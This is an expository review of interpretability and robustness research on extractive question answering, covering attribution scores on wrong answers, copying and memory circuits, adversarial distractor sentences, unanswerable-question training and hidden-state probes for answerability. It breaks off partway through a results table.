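The best-known example of attribution applied to a wrong answer is in *How to Explain HuggingFace BERT for Question Answering NLP Models* (2020), a blog post from the applied research group Fast Forward Labs. The question is which country ruled Macedonia, and the passage contains the answer, Achaemenid Persia. BERT-base answered correctly, with a high gradient score on "subordinate". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, also had a high score on "subordinate" but a higher one on "dominant", and it returned a wrong answer from the text near "dominant".

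For each position, the code in *How to Explain HuggingFace BERT for Question Answering NLP Models* computes how strongly the scores of the predicted start and end respond to a change of word, pooling the effects of all possible replacements. The result has no sign, so a high score on "dominant" means that changing the word would affect the wrong answer's score, but not in which direction. The word could have been lowering that score, and nobody removed it and ran the model again. The attribution therefore does not show that "dominant" caused the wrong answer.

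The post covers eight question-passage pairs. It notes that when BERT gave a null answer, most tokens had low scores, and suggests that such scores could help to measure confidence. But the code divides every score by the largest one in the text, so the top token always gets 1. Low scores on the rest show that the sensitivity was concentrated in a few places, but not how large it was. BERT-large answered seven of the eight questions correctly, so at least seven were answerable. BERT-base answered five and abstained on three, so at least two of its three null answers were cases of over-abstention. If the pattern is real, it may reflect a model missing an answer rather than recognising that there is none.

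### Comparisons with human explanations

In a larger study, *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) compared attributions with the words that people consider important. They used integrated gradients to rank the words of SQuAD passages for each of four models, then removed words from the top of the ranking until the model's answer became wrong. They took the removed words as the model's rationale, which averaged 7.2% of the passage for BERT and 21.5% for DCN, an older network.

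For 500 questions, pairs of annotators marked the words in the passage they thought mattered most for finding the answer. Precision is the share of the model's rationale that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the words they marked that appear in the model's rationale. The abstract reports about 40–80% precision and 6–19% recall. These ranges do not match the detailed results, which depend heavily on whether the answer itself counts.

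| Model | Precision with answer | Recall with answer | Precision without answer | Recall without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95% | 17% | 23% | 5% |
| BiDAF | 86% | 20% | 29% | 9% |
| DCN | 65% | 27% | 23% | 14% |
| QANet | 83% | 20% | 28% | 8% |

Most of the agreement comes from the answer span. For the question of what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, BERT's rationale was only "Nobel Prize". The procedure favors this result because the search stops once the answer is deleted and can no longer be copied. Low recall is therefore weak evidence that BERT did not use the other words.

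Some rationales suggest that a model reached a correct answer for a doubtful reason. One question asked what colour trousers the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, and the passage mentions "white jerseys with matching white pants". The relevant phrase in DCN's rationale was "white jerseys". If a passage gave only the colour of the jerseys, the question would be unanswerable, but a model relying on that phrase might still return "white". The study used only answerable questions and analysed the words behind correct answers, so it did not test such passages.

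### Highly weighted wrong candidates behind correct answers

Misleading words that get high weight when a model answers falsely may get the same weight when it answers correctly. An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020), shows that this can happen. It computed integrated gradients separately at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. It also examined 799 SQuAD questions that began with phrases such as "how many" or "how much", for which the other numbers in the passage are tempting wrong answers.

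The researchers measured the share of a passage's numbers that were among the five highest-scoring words at each layer. It rose from 5.6% at the bottom layer to 17.7% at the second-highest. In one example, the model was asked how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos had made. "Eight", "four" and "second" all got high weight in the later layers, although only "eight" was the answer and "second" was irrelevant. The model still answered correctly, and its exact-match score on the 799 questions was 87.35%. Its confidence was 86.5% on questions of this kind whose passages held several numbers, compared with 80.4% on other types of question.

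The count does not exclude the correct number, so some of the rise may reflect growing weight on that number. The example still shows that a wrong candidate can get high weight without becoming the output. A model may need to process "four" to rule it out. Anyone who examined only false answers would often find such words and could easily mistake them for the cause. A fair comparison also needs correct answers to similar questions.

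### Separate circuits for the passage and for memory

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a language model that carry information to the answer. A circuit is a small set of such parts, typically attention heads and feed-forward layers, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Basu, Morariu and colleagues looked for one circuit that copies an answer from the passage and another that supplies an answer learned in training (*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, 2025).

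They started with factual questions and had a larger model write a short passage for each. To study copying, they replaced the true answer in the passage with a similar one, so that the Space Needle was in New York instead of Seattle, and the smaller model answered "New York". To study memory, they replaced the answer with something unrelated, such as a dash, and the smaller model answered "Seattle". This memory condition is close to an unanswerable question because the passage no longer gives the building's location, so "Seattle" is an invention by the definition used here, even though it is true.

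The circuit behind an answer was found by running the model on the normal input and on a version with an unrelated subject and answer, then copying the activity of one part from the altered run into the normal run. If the original answer became much less probable, that part belonged to the circuit. In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, replacing the activity of about ten attention heads was enough to remove nearly all the probability of an answer copied from the input. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and more heavily on the feed-forward layers, and the two circuits overlapped little.

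One head in the copying circuit attended almost entirely to the answer in the passage, so its attention could serve as a quick attribution method. In the memory condition, the model output "Seattle", but the head still attended to the token that had replaced the city's name. Someone who read this head's attention as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the answer came from the passage. A high attention weight can therefore mark where an answer belongs even when the answer didn't come from there.

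Basu and colleagues also switched models from memory to copying. When they increased the attention to the replacement token in the main layers of the copying circuit, the model returned that token for 92% of the questions. Neutralising the main feed-forward layers of the memory circuit had the same effect in 68% of cases. This is strong evidence that the circuits affect the output. It also suggests a risk for unanswerable questions. Neither circuit is a mechanism for abstaining, so pushing a model towards its passage could replace an invented answer, such as "Seattle", with a wrong extraction, such as a dash.

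### Attribution on passages without the answer

Few studies apply token attribution to passages that lack the answer, and none of them seems to be large. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (Arkhangelskaia and Dutta, 2019) applies DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation, to a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, but its worked example is answerable. The example asks when Beyoncé started to become popular, and in the output layer the weight falls on the correct answer, "late 1990s". *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tests its variant of integrated gradients on 950 SQuAD pairs, from a version whose size matches SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions.

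The course report *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)* (San Joaquin and Skubacz, 2022) provides some direct evidence. San Joaquin and Skubacz trained a classifier on BERT's output to predict whether a passage answers a question, then applied integrated gradients to five answerable and five unanswerable examples. Full stops and commas were among the strongest signs of an answerable question, while question marks and dashes were among the strongest signs of an unanswerable one. When they replaced the full stops and commas in answerable examples with question marks and dashes, the classifier became less confident in many cases and changed its prediction in some.

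The edit shows that punctuation affected this classifier. But replacing every full stop and comma also produces very strange text, and the experiment did not include equally large changes to low-scoring words for comparison. The classifier only predicts a label, so the experiment cannot explain why a model that selects spans returns a particular phrase.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that giving relevant words too little weight may matter as much as giving irrelevant words too much. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) used AttnLRP to explain why Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters preferred a wrong token to a better one in instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. When the smallest model wrote a comma despite being told not to, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the error, though it did in a larger model.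 Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In one set of 20 instruction-following errors, annotators found this pattern alone in 70% of cases, too much weight on irrelevant words alone in 5%, and both in 25%.

This resembles the near-zero weight on "after" in the Early Gothic example, but none of the benchmarks tests answering from a passage. The sample is also selective, because Tan and colleagues kept only the errors they could correct by replacing a single token. These made up between 17% and 41% of the failures on each benchmark.

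When a model invents an answer, the passage may contain no misleading token. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) applies relevance propagation to text that models write from retrieved documents. In its examples, linking words such as "the" depend mostly on the words just before them, while words with more content also depend on distant parts of the context. Unsupported content words depended mostly on the words just before them, as linking words do. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a similar error in models that operate web pages and sometimes name a button that is not there. In those cases, the later layers converged on labels such as "Search" and "Enter", which are plausible on most websites. Both findings suggest that an invented answer can come from a general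 expectation, which scoring the words of the passage would not reveal.

### Cause, topic marker or artefact

A high attribution score on a misleading token can therefore mean at least three things. The token may have caused the false answer, meaning the model would have abstained or answered differently without it. The token may only mark the topic and raise the scores of everything related to that topic, including the null answer. Or the attribution score may be an artefact of the method, caused for instance by an unsuitable baseline.

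Attributing only the false answer's score cannot distinguish a word that caused the answer from one that merely marks the topic. In the invented example, the span score of "Norman" was 4.8 and the null score 4.0, a margin of 0.8. Without "architecture", the scores would be 0.8 and 2.5 and the model would abstain, so the word was a cause of the false answer. If the null score had instead been −0.5 + 4a + 0.5c, it would still be 4.0 for the full question, but removing "architecture" would lower both scores by 4. The margin would stay at 0.8, and the model would still output "Norman". The attribution of the span score would be the same in both cases, with "architecture" ranked highest.

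The three readings predict different results when someone replaces the token and runs the model again:

| Reading | Score of the false answer | Null score and scores of other spans | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Falls | Fall less, or rise | Abstention or another answer |
| Topic marker | Falls | Fall by about as much | Same false answer |
| Artefact | Hardly changes | Hardly change | Same false answer |

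For a model that writes its answer, the probability of a refusal such as "unanswerable" can stand in for the null score.

Replacing a word can damage the text, so as a control the researcher should replace low-scoring words in a similar way and check that this has less effect. Mudrakarta and colleagues did something close to this with their image model. They put phrases built from highly weighted words, such as "in not a lot of words", in front of every question. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with all three phrases. Three phrases built from low-weight words reduced accuracy only to 46.9%, so the scores on the highly weighted words were not just artefacts.

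Tan and colleagues report that masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop a model from producing its wrong token. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, a 2025 paper on models that read images, similarly reports that removing a small part of an image was enough to stop a model from reporting an object that was not there. Such edits are better evidence of what caused an answer than a heat map is. But a model that no longer gives one wrong answer may give another, so a test on unanswerable questions should also record whether the model abstains.

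The test should also replace likely pairs of words together, in case they are redundant. If the highly weighted token is the false answer itself, deleting it reveals little, and replacing it with another name of the same type is a better test. Abdumalikov and colleagues did this on a large scale, and the model usually copied the substitute. They did not compute attributions, so their experiment cannot show whether the words around the name had high scores.

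Those words may act indirectly. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes context words that carry information about the answer from words that direct the model's attention to the name it copies. "Early Gothic" could cause the answer "Norman" by directing attention to that name. Blocking particular attention heads can test this without changing the text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the smallest set of heads whose removal stops a distracting sentence from influencing the output. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports changes to heads that weaken the influence of factual distractors and better preserve the model's answers to prompts without distractors.

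SQuAD 2.0 could support a large test of the three readings because it includes the highlighted wrong answers and closely matched questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected. A researcher could compute attributions for each false answer, replace the words with the highest attribution scores and, separately, matched control words, and record the span and null scores after each edit. Running the same edits on the answerable questions would show whether the supposedly misleading words have the same effect when the model is right.

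## Why related text draws a false answer

Text related to a question can lead a model to a false answer because choosing such text usually gives the right answer in training. When every training passage contains the answer, the answer is often the only phrase that matches both the question's topic and the type of answer required. In those cases, a model that matches only topic and type makes no errors, so training does little to correct it. This kind of rule, which works on the training data without doing the actual task, is called a shortcut.

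In the Early Gothic example, the shortcut leads to "Norman". It also leads to "Norman" when the question is which style came before Early Gothic, but there the answer is correct, so training on that question would not expose the shortcut's fault.

Some answerable questions do require a model to use the relation. SQuAD also asks which style came after Norman in England and which came before it. "Anglo-Saxon" and "Early Gothic" both fit the topic and type, so a model must use "before" and "after" to choose between them. But if one candidate is always right, a model only has to learn to rank the candidates, not to reject them all. It could answer both questions correctly and still return "Norman" when asked what came after Early Gothic, even though the passage doesn't say.

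Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, trained BERT on SQuAD 1.1 questions whose passages contained only one expression of the right type, such as one date for a "when" question, so training didn't require ranking candidates. The test passages contained several expressions of the right type. In a second version, they added training questions with swapped names and labelled them unanswerable. As a control, they shuffled the original training and test examples together and split them again.

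| Answer type | F1, one candidate per training passage | F1, with unanswerable questions added | F1, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

Comparison with the control overstates the harm, because the control's test set also includes the easier passages with one candidate. The first two columns use the same test questions, so comparing them is fairer. Every test question had an answer, yet training on unanswerable questions improved the scores by 3.5 to 10.9 points. This suggests that the added questions taught the model to use more of the question when choosing among candidates.

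### Distractors that match topic and type

Jia and Liang (2017) gave the first large demonstration of the problem with the distractor attack that Mudrakarta and colleagues later analysed using attribution. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* tested the attack on sixteen published models. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gave the answer, John Elway. When Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, BiDAF, a reading network from 2016, changed its correct answer to "Jeff Dean".

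Each distractor contained a fake answer of the right type. Crowdworkers produced up to five usable versions of each, and the attack used whichever one lowered the model's score most. On 1,000 questions, the models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a version picked at random, it fell to about 47, so the effect did not depend on tailoring the sentence to each model.

People were much less affected. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 under a random version of the attack and to 79.5 under the stronger one. Under the stronger attack, only 27.3% of their new errors came from the distractor, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

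The pattern of errors fits word matching. Among the questions that BiDAF still answered correctly under attack, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. A distractor made by changing one word of a long question still shares many words with that question. BiDAF also answered correctly under attack more often when the passage repeated four consecutive words of the question. A distractor could sometimes mislead a model without offering a plausible answer. One model, asked how Kenya curbs corruption, answered "corruption" when the added sentence said that Tanzania was curbing it.

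These passages still contained the right answer, and the models could not abstain. But a model that scores a distractor above the correct span would probably also choose the distractor if that span were missing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which text attracts a false answer than of how often a model that can abstain would give one.

### Answers that survive a change of question

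If a model relies on topic and type, its answer should often stay the same when the question changes in other ways. Welbl and colleagues tested this on a large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which could give a null answer. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish attack, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

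An automatic search for such cases replaced names in each question with others of the same kind. It could run for up to six rounds and try thousands of altered questions. It succeeded only if the model gave its original answer to an altered question with a higher probability than before, which happened for 54.7% of the questions that the model had originally answered.

Welbl and colleagues checked 100 of the successes by hand and judged 84 to be valid questions with a different answer or none. If the same share of all successes is valid, the success rate is about 46%. Swapping other words, such as verbs, succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51 of 100 checked examples were valid. These rates come from a large search for the worst case, so they do not estimate how often the model fails on ordinary unanswerable questions.

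Training on SQuAD 2.0 did reduce the problem. In a smaller search, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions for the model trained on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 70% for a model trained on SQuAD 1.1. "What" questions made up 42.1% of the successful attacks and 56.4% of the failed ones. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "what" gives little information about the type of answer, so a model cannot rely on type alone. This fits the idea that models use answer type as a shortcut, although "what" questions may differ from others in other ways.

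Adding questions with randomly swapped names, labelled unanswerable, to the training data reduced the success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%. The model did nearly as well on names it had not seen in this training, so it had not simply memorised the replacements. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5, but F1 rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable questions and fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable ones, probably because the model abstained more often on both.

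### Learning from random passages

A model trained on examples meant to defeat one shortcut can learn another. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with a distractor at the end of each training passage, which raised its F1 under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake names used in training. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varies both the position of the distractor and the fake answer.

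Unanswerable examples carry the same risk. The easiest way to make one is to pair a question with a random passage, as Ella Neeman and colleagues did with Natural Questions in 2022. Abdumalikov and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XL on Neeman's data, in which each question appears either with a passage that answers it or with a random passage and the label "unanswerable". They tested the model on random passages and on two kinds of passage written by ChatGPT.

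The first kind of passage discusses the question without giving the answer. For the King Joffrey question, it praises the actor without naming him. The second kind mentions the answer in another context. For the same question, it describes Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin. The researchers also trained a version of the model with unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 added, and repeated the experiments with the smaller T5-Large. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

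| Model and unanswerable training examples | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, random passages only | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| T5-XL, SQuAD 2.0 added | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| T5-Large, random passages only | 98.3% | 0.8% | 78.2% |
| T5-Large, SQuAD 2.0 added | 98.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

When random passages are the only unanswerable training examples, a model can get almost every label right by checking whether the passage is related to the question, because related passages contain the answer and unrelated ones almost never do. The fall from 98.0% to 1.1% strongly suggests that T5-XL learned to check relatedness instead of answerability. The model abstained reliably on random passages, so a missing null answer did not cause the failure.

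The result also shows that a passage's topic alone can lead a model to answer, even when the passage contains no plausible answer. The King Joffrey passage contains no actor's name, so the model had no phrase of the right type to copy. If the other passages were similar, most of the model's answers must have been inventions or phrases of the wrong type.

Passages that mentioned the true answer had a weaker effect. Abdumalikov and colleagues suggest that the model's prior knowledge of the answer interfered with abstention. Another possibility is that these passages were still somewhat related to the question, since the one about Gleeson mentions his retirement from acting and the question asks for an actor. Replacing his name in these passages would have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers made such replacements only in their second experiment.

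The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are related to their passages, so a model can't use relatedness to detect them. The passages also contain a plausible wrong answer, which randomly paired passages may lack. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Omer Levy and others in which 65% of automatically created unanswerable examples had no plausible answer. A model can reject such a passage just because it contains nothing of the type the question asks for.

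The near-perfect scores after adding SQuAD 2.0 don't show that the model checks whether a passage supports an answer. All the related test passages were one or two sentences written by ChatGPT, and the results include no answerable passages from the same source. A model that abstained on anything resembling ChatGPT's writing would get the same scores. Abdumalikov and colleagues also don't report how this model performed on passages that discuss the question and then name a tempting answer, which are probably the hardest test.

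### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Their second experiment used such passages, but with a T5-XL model whose training did not allow for missing answers. When a substitute of the same type replaced the true answer, this model copied the name about ten percentage points less often and invented an answer more often. T5-Large's copying rate fell by a similar amount, from 68.1% to 58.0%.

Abdumalikov and colleagues call this preference for familiar answers confirmation bias. They point out that T5-XL copied the true answer more than 28 times as often as anything else in the passage. But it also copied the substitute about 19 times as often as anything else, so the name's type and place in the passage must explain most of this difference.

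Familiarity may explain the remaining difference of about ten points, but replacing the names could also have made the passages less coherent. ChatGPT wrote each passage around the true answer, so if another actor's name replaces Gleeson's, the remaining details of Gleeson's life may not fit the new name. Those details could also lead the model to recall Gleeson and give his name, which would count as an invention because it is no longer in the text. The paper does not report how many of the invented answers were the original true ones. Having ChatGPT write new passages around the substitutes would be a cleaner test.

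### Patterns in hard negatives

Hard negatives can contain patterns of their own. In the sample of SQuAD 2.0 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted, 29% depended on an antonym or an added or removed negation. A model could learn to find the sentence that best matches the question and abstain if one word in that sentence conflicts with the question. This rule would work for the Early Gothic question, but it could fail when the answer is in another sentence.

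In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) found signs of such a rule. They trained BERT and two improved versions of it, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. They then added a distractor to the passages of answerable questions and measured F1. In a further test, they removed the null-answer option from the models trained on SQuAD 2.0.

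| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, null answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

The models trained on unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0) seemed less robust to distractors than the SQuAD 1.1 models, but much of the loss came from abstaining too often. Distractors changed a right answer into a wrong one on 8% to 11% of questions for the SQuAD 2.0 models, compared with 25% to 29% for the SQuAD 1.1 models. On another 15% to 21% of questions, the SQuAD 2.0 models switched from a right answer to a null answer. With the null answer removed, they outperformed the SQuAD 1.1 models by 4.6 to 7.2 points.

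So these models had learned to give distractors less weight as answers, but they often failed to select the sentence that answered the question. The SQuAD 2.0 models also did better across five other datasets with distractors added, averaging 42.3 F1 without the null answer, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 models. Removing the null answer, however, requires knowing that every question has an answer.

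To test whether the models based their decision on a single sentence, Tran and colleagues built distractors that closely copied the question but put "not" before an adjective. For example, one question asked which choice is typically left independent, and its distractor said that the "base64 choice" is left "not independent". The passage still contained the right answer, "encoding". F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, and on 38% to 45% of questions the models switched from a right answer to a null answer.

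Tran and colleagues conclude that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and use it to judge whether the question is answerable. If so, training on hard negatives has added a check to topic matching without replacing it. The size of the effect is less certain, because strange wording in the distractors may have caused some of the null answers. Of 100 distractors inspected, nearly half were meaningful but not fluent, and another 8 made no sense.

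They also added ordinary distractors to the passages for unanswerable questions, which is the closest test of what happens when a related passage lacks the answer. On 10% to 11% of all these questions, the models switched from a correct null answer to a false answer. On another 7% to 10% they switched the other way, so F1 fell by only 1.1 to 3.8 points, a drop that understates how often one related sentence changed the decision. Some of the new null answers may also have been right for the wrong reason, because a model could have rejected the distractor without checking the rest of the passage.

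### Unanswerable questions in real use

Questions that people actually ask tend to lack an answer for other reasons. According to Abdumalikov and colleagues, the Natural Questions team found no relevant passage for 50.5% of its initial questions and no straightforward answer for another 14.7%. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset. Some needed an article that the search had not found or facts from several places. Others were vague or rested on a false premise. Learning to spot an antonym would not help much with most of these.

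Evidence from other datasets suggests that what models learn from one dataset does not always transfer to another. Tran and colleagues cite research in which models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did poorly on other data. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) evaluated BERT-based models across five datasets, using tests that included missing or incorrect data and changes to the question. No dataset was robust to all the tests.

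Larger language models also give false answers when retrieved text lacks the information they need. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that all the models it tested often did this instead of abstaining, and that Gemma 27B, the smallest, had particular trouble. The models abstained less often with retrieved text than without it. This could be because related text encourages an answer, or because the text supplied more answers.

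The models in *Sufficient Context* also answered many questions correctly without sufficient text, so memory may partly explain why they answer instead of abstaining. Grading that rewards guessing may also contribute. A test for topic matching in such a model would compare random passages with related ones, all lacking the answer. Ideally, the passages would describe fictitious people and events, like those in RepLiQA, so that the model could not answer from memory. Adding answerable passages from the same source would show whether the model had learned to recognise a missing answer or only to abstain more often.

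## What the model's hidden states register about a missing answer

Topic matching helps explain why a phrase like "Norman" scores well, but it doesn't show whether the model detected that the answer was missing. A model that failed to detect this needs better reading comprehension, while one that detected it and answered anyway already has the necessary information and only needs a different way of deciding whether to answer.

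The output alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers examine hidden states, the vectors that a network computes for each token at each layer. An answerability signal is information in these vectors that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Evidence for such a signal comes from thousands of questions in several datasets, so it is much stronger than the attribution evidence. Only a few experiments have altered the signal to test its effects.

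### What a hint in the prompt changes

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, on questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other added a hint telling the model to give a reply such as "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

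The researchers scored only whether the model tried to answer, not whether its answer was correct. The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, as a range across the three models. For comparison, the second column gives the F1 of a program that always abstains, which follows from each dataset's share of unanswerable questions. The last column gives the F1 of a classifier that reads the models' hidden states.

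| Dataset | Always abstaining | Models without hint | Models with hint | Classifier on hidden states, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.7 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 |
| Natural Questions | 81.6 | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 |
| MuSiQue | 57.4 | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 |

The hint raised Flan-T5-xxl's score on Natural Questions from 5.7 to 85.6. It added no information about the passage, so the model must already have been able to detect at least some of the missing answers. But 69% of these test questions are unanswerable, so always abstaining would score almost as high. SQuAD 2.0 gives clearer evidence, because models given the hint scored far above the 66.7 that always abstaining would get. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

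Replies that the models almost gave also suggest that the models register when an answer is missing. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial replies at each step, extends them, and finally outputs the most probable complete one. Slobodkin and colleagues checked all k final replies and changed the output to "unanswerable" if any was an abstention. With k = 3 and no hint, this raised Flan-UL2's detection score on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 65.4.

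The substitution lowered F1 on answerable questions by at most 8.7 points across all models, datasets and beam sizes, so the abstentions appeared mainly on unanswerable questions, even though a wider search could find them for any question. In these cases the model resembles a span-selecting model whose null score is just below the score of its best span.

### A linear boundary in the hidden states

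The classifier in the table is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from hidden states while the language model itself stays unchanged. For each model and dataset, Slobodkin and colleagues took the last-layer hidden state h of the first token in the reply. They trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples:

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

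The probe learns the vector w and the number b from the labels. Its two predictions are separated by a plane in the space of hidden states, so a high score means that the two kinds of question lie mostly on opposite sides of that plane. Adding the hint barely changed the probe's scores in most cases, although it had greatly changed the models' replies.

A rough calculation from the SQuAD 2.0 scores suggests that the probe could have caught at least about three quarters of the false answers Flan-T5-xxl gave without the hint. The model scored 37.3, so if most of its abstentions were right, it abstained on about 23% of the unanswerable questions and answered the other 77% falsely. To score 89.9, the probe must have detected at least 82% of the unanswerable questions, so it missed at most 18%. Even if the model answered every missed question falsely, the probe would have caught at least 59 of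 every 77 false answers.

For most of these false answers, the hidden states therefore contained a detectable sign that the passage lacked the answer. This does not prove that the model used the sign, because a probe learns from labels and can find information that has no effect on the output.

To test whether the signal had an effect, the researchers removed it from Flan-UL2 with a method that changes hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering the label. They fitted the method on SQuAD 2.0 and applied it when the model generated its first token. The detection score fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and from 65.4 to 32.7 when they substituted abstentions from the beam.

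F1 on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8, so the model's ability to answer them stayed mostly intact. The result is good evidence that the erased information contributes to abstention, but it covers only one model and one dataset. Removing an unrelated direction as a control would show how much of the fall comes from disturbing the model in general.

The model chooses its next token from the last layer, so a probe there may partly detect that the model is about to write "unanswerable". In plots of the hidden states compressed to three dimensions, unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway formed a separate group, between the answerable questions and those on which it correctly abstained. The model gave answers to both the first group and the answerable questions, so a difference between answering and abstaining cannot explain why the two separate. The first group's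 middle position suggests that the signal that a question is unanswerable was present but weaker when the model gave a false answer.

### Finding a single direction

Lavi and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a single direction in the space of hidden states, which they chose for its effect on the model's output. They used their prompt that allows the reply "unanswerable" and read the hidden states at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, after the model had processed the whole input but before it had written anything.

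The procedure starts with M unanswerable and N answerable examples. At a given layer and token position, let uⱼ be the hidden state for the j-th unanswerable example and aᵢ that for the i-th answerable one. The candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = (1/M) Σⱼ uⱼ − (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ

Every combination of layer and position gives one candidate. To compare them, the researchers added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, so that h became h + v, and let the model continue. They then measured how probable the first token of "unanswerable" had become. If pᵢ is this probability for the i-th of K validation examples, the steering score is

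ψ = (1/K) Σᵢ [log pᵢ − log(1 − pᵢ)]

The score ψ is the average log-odds of starting to abstain. A probability of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.4, and a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. The candidate with the highest ψ becomes the final direction v*. It came from layer 16 of 32 on all four datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 for Gemma-3-12B-IT.

A new question gets a score from its hidden state h at the chosen layer and position:

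φ = h · v* / ‖v*‖

The division by the length of v* makes φ the distance that h extends along the direction. The method classifies the question as unanswerable if φ is above a threshold τ. The researchers set τ on the validation examples, where each possible threshold gives a true positive rate TPR (the share of unanswerable questions that it flags) and a false positive rate FPR (the share of answerable questions that it flags by mistake). They chose the threshold with the smallest value of

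√((1 − TPR)² + FPR²)

In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the average hidden state is (4, 5) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the averages score 6.4 and 1.4. If the Early Gothic question has the hidden state (3, 2), it scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. A threshold of 3.9, halfway between the averages, would wrongly classify it as answerable, while a threshold of 3 would classify it correctly.

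BERT's null score, S·C + E·C, is also the dot product of a hidden state with a fixed vector, since it equals (S + E)·C. The direction method in effect constructs a null score for models that lack one, but compares it with a fixed threshold instead of the score of the best answer.

### How well the direction carries over

For each of SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, Lavi and colleagues used 1,200 examples to find directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. They compared the direction with a logistic-regression classifier like that of Slobodkin and colleagues. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that each method detects.

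| Method | Llama-3-8B recall, same dataset | Gemma-3-12B recall, same dataset | Average fall in recall on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 83.6% | 81.9% | 7.4% |
| Trained classifier | 87.0% | 86.4% | 30.2% |

Both methods detected more unanswerable questions than either prompt did. The classifier did slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but its performance dropped much more on other datasets, which suggests that it had partly learned features specific to its training data. A difference of averages is less able to fit such details.

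The average fall for the direction is small because large changes partly cancel out. These changes occur because a threshold set on one dataset can be far too low or too high for another. The following results are for Llama-3-8B. Calibration means resetting the threshold on validation examples from the new dataset without changing the direction.

| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable detected | Answerable recognised | Unanswerable detected, calibrated | Answerable recognised, calibrated |
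|---|---|---|---|---|---|
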